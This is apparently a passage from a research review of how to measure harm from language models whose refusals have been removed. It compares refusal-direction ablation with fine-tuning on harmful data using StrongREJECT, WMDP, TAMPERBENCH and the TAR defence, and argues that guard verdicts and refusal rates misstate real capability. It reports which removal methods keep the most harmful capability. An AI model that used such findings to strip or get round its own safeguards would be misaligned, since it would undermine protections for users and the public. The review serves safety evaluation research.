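| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
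| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

They conclude that the gap between original and altered models widens with size, and that larger models may be more dangerous once their safeguards are removed. The figures support both conclusions, but the gap widens in a different way in each model family.

Among the ablated Llama models, the product of accuracy and compliance roughly doubles between 1B and 70B. Each factor rises by almost half, so the larger model's extra knowledge accounts for only about half of the growth. In the Qwen family, the gap between the original and ablated models grows from 0.10 to 0.65, mainly because the larger originals refuse more. The original 1.5B model already complied with 75% of the biology questions, so ablation could change little.

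Every ablated model in the table above about 7 billion parameters complies with at least 98% of the questions. Compliance rates therefore cannot distinguish these models, even though their accuracy ranges from 0.74 to 0.84. If a guard-unsafe rate mostly tracks compliance, it will not distinguish them either.

The researchers had no good ablated version of the largest Llama, the 405B model. A version they fine-tuned on harmful requests had an accuracy of 0.85 and a compliance rate of 0.80, for a product of 0.68. That is the highest product among the Llama 3 models they fine-tuned this way, but it is lower than the ablated 70B model's, so the kind of alteration can matter more than a large difference in size.

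### Two kinds of refusal removal compared

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compares refusal-direction ablation with retraining on data that include harmful examples. Halloran applied both methods to six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The table averages the published results over the six models. In the attack tests, a model tries to write a prompt that makes another model comply with a harmful request. In the cyber test, a judge decides whether an answer helps with a requested cyber attack.

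| Measure | Original | Retrained | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on StrongREJECT | 74% | 31% | 32% |
| Successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 52% | 67% |
| Successful attacks on Qwen3 4B | 54% | 55% | 67% |
| Answers that help with cyber attacks | 82% | 87% | 92% |
| Summaries with factual inconsistencies | 34% | 76% | 33% |

Retraining lowered the refusal rate more on three of the six models and ablation lowered it more on the other three, so the two methods look equivalent by that measure. The retrained models, however, were on average no better than the originals at attacking Llama and made far more factual errors in summaries. The ablated models were better than the originals at attacking Llama and summarised about as accurately as before. Across seven tests of general ability, retraining lowered scores by an average of 13.4% and ablation by 2.2%.

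For Qwen3 4B Thinking, one of the reasoning models, refusal rates were a poor guide to capability. Retraining cut its refusal rate from 81% to 35%, but its success in attacking Llama also fell, from 68% to 50%, as did the share of its answers that helped with cyber attacks, from 81% to 60%. After ablation, the model still refused 71% of StrongREJECT's requests, but its success against Llama rose to 78%. Someone who compared only refusal rates would judge the retrained version more dangerous than the ablated one.

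Halloran concludes that lower refusal is necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability. The results support "not sufficient" well. "Necessary" is true of a single request, since a model can't help with something it declines, but a low refusal rate on one list of requests isn't necessary for giving help on another. The original Llama 3.1 8B refused 98.4% of StrongREJECT's requests and still gave useful help on 98.1% of the separate cyber requests.

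Some of these measures also depend on judges. Llama 3.1 8B judged which attacks had succeeded, and no one carried out the cyber attacks. Halloran scored refusals with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned evaluator, which gives one overall score and no separate label for refusal, so some of the counted refusals may be weak answers. The difference in summaries is too large for small judging errors to explain.

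### Limiting how much ability an alteration may cost

A researcher who searches for the alteration with the highest harm score may end up with a broken model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *TAMPERBENCH* by pairing StrongREJECT with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. They altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways, tried 40 configurations of each, and kept the version with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lost at most 10% of the original model's MMLU-Pro score.

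Even with this limit, each of the 21 models had an altered version that scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, so the limit doesn't eliminate the danger.

The limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy excludes some misleading cases. The original Qwen3 8B answered 59% of the questions correctly, so the limit allows a fall to about 53%. When Hossain and colleagues maximised the StrongREJECT score alone, the highest-scoring version answered only 18% correctly. They doubt that such a model could give an attacker much practical help. Its answers still scored as harmful on StrongREJECT, whose formula includes specificity and convincingness, because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong.

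A harm score alone can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a less capable model look well protected. After malicious alterations, Qwen3 0.6B Base averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT and Qwen3 8B Base averaged 0.84, although they refused at almost the same rates, 12% and 10%. If the smaller model had also refused 10% of the time, its score would have risen only to about 0.78, so most of the difference comes from its worse answers. Those answers may well be less dangerous, but they don't show that the smaller model's safety training is harder to remove.

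TAR, a defence that trains a model to resist tampering, raises a similar problem. It lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B Instruct by 0.12, but it also made the model much less capable overall. Before any tampering, the defended model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. The defence did have some real effect, since after tampering the defended model refused 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the undefended one.

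### What multiple-choice tests leave out

TAR's score was low partly because of the answer format. The defended model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, and often wrote out one of the options instead. When a language model graded the same answers by meaning, the score rose from 18% to 24%. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this formatting problem by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the letters, but their method counts knowledge that the model might fail to express in an actual answer.

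Multiple-choice accuracy can also stay level while written answers get worse. After fine-tuning on harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions stayed at 0.73, but a judge's score for the quality of its answers to 100 harmless written-answer trivia questions fell from 0.93 to 0.70. The ablated version scored 0.92 on the same trivia questions. Multiplying accuracy by compliance may therefore overstate how useful a fine-tuned model's answers are, and the problem seems smaller after ablation.

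A limit on lost ability can miss the same problem. Hossain and colleagues defend their choice of MMLU-Pro by noting that when scores on it fall by at least 10%, scores on four other tests also fall by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. That doesn't show how often the other scores fall that much when the MMLU-Pro score doesn't. In Halloran's study, retraining lowered Qwen3 4B's score on MMLU, an older version of the test, from 70.6 to 65.8, a relative loss of 7% that would pass a 10% limit. Yet the model's score for following instructions fell from 86.8 to 54.7, and the share of its summaries with factual inconsistencies rose from 34% to 67%.

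Another weakness of the product is that its two factors come from different questions. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the product would be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP. Choosing the right option is also easier than writing out a procedure. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with a probability equal to its accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.74, it would complete about 5% of such tasks, and at 0.84 about 17%. Real steps aren't independent, and a user might catch some mistakes, but the example shows how a small difference in accuracy could become a large difference in usefulness.

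### Whether accuracy should matter to a guard

A guard's developer could fairly object that guards are meant to detect policy violations, and that most policies prohibit bomb recipes whether or not they work. A company that filters a chatbot can't test every recipe, and it has good reason to block the ones that don't work, since people can also injure themselves by following bad instructions.

The objection is right about filtering, but it doesn't justify using guard verdicts to measure harm. If accuracy is irrelevant to the label, the label can't be evidence that an answer is accurate, so researchers who need to know whether answers are accurate must measure that separately.

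For some requests it doesn't need to know, because the text itself does the harm.

| Kind of answer | When it does harm | Effect of a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Harassing message | When the target reads it | Usually none |
| Fake news story | When readers believe it | None, unless it makes the story less believable |
| Instructions for malware or a weapon | When someone follows them and they work | Usually makes the answer less useful, though it may cause an accident |
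| Medical advice | When someone follows it and it is wrong | Causes the harm |

Guard verdicts are most informative for harassment, because the text being classified contains everything that matters except who will read it. Even for harassment, the judge has to assess the content of the response, since Mei and colleagues describe models that appear to accept a request for abusive text and then write a rebuttal of it. For fake news, StrongREJECT's rating of convincingness is close to what a researcher wants to know, and a WMDP score would be irrelevant.

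Accuracy matters most for instructions, because accurate harmful instructions are more dangerous, and an unsafe label alone is the weakest measure of harm there. With medical advice, a model with better medical knowledge would normally do less damage, so multiplying compliance by accuracy would wrongly make it look more dangerous.

Common request lists mix requests where the harm depends on an accurate answer with requests where the text itself can do most of the harm. StrongREJECT has six categories, and three of them (hate, disinformation and sexual content) are of the second kind. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, about half of the labelled successes were misinformation, and a low score for factual accuracy would not have been a reason to discount that half.

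When a study includes requests for both abusive messages and technical instructions, it can separate them and test only the instructions for accuracy. Suppose a guard correctly flags 80 of an uncensored model's 100 answers, and the flagged answers are 30 abusive messages and 50 sets of technical instructions. If experts find that 20 of the sets of instructions would work, then 50 of the 100 answers could do the requested harm. Applying the instructions' 40% success rate to all 80 flagged answers would give 32, which wrongly treats most of the abuse as harmless.
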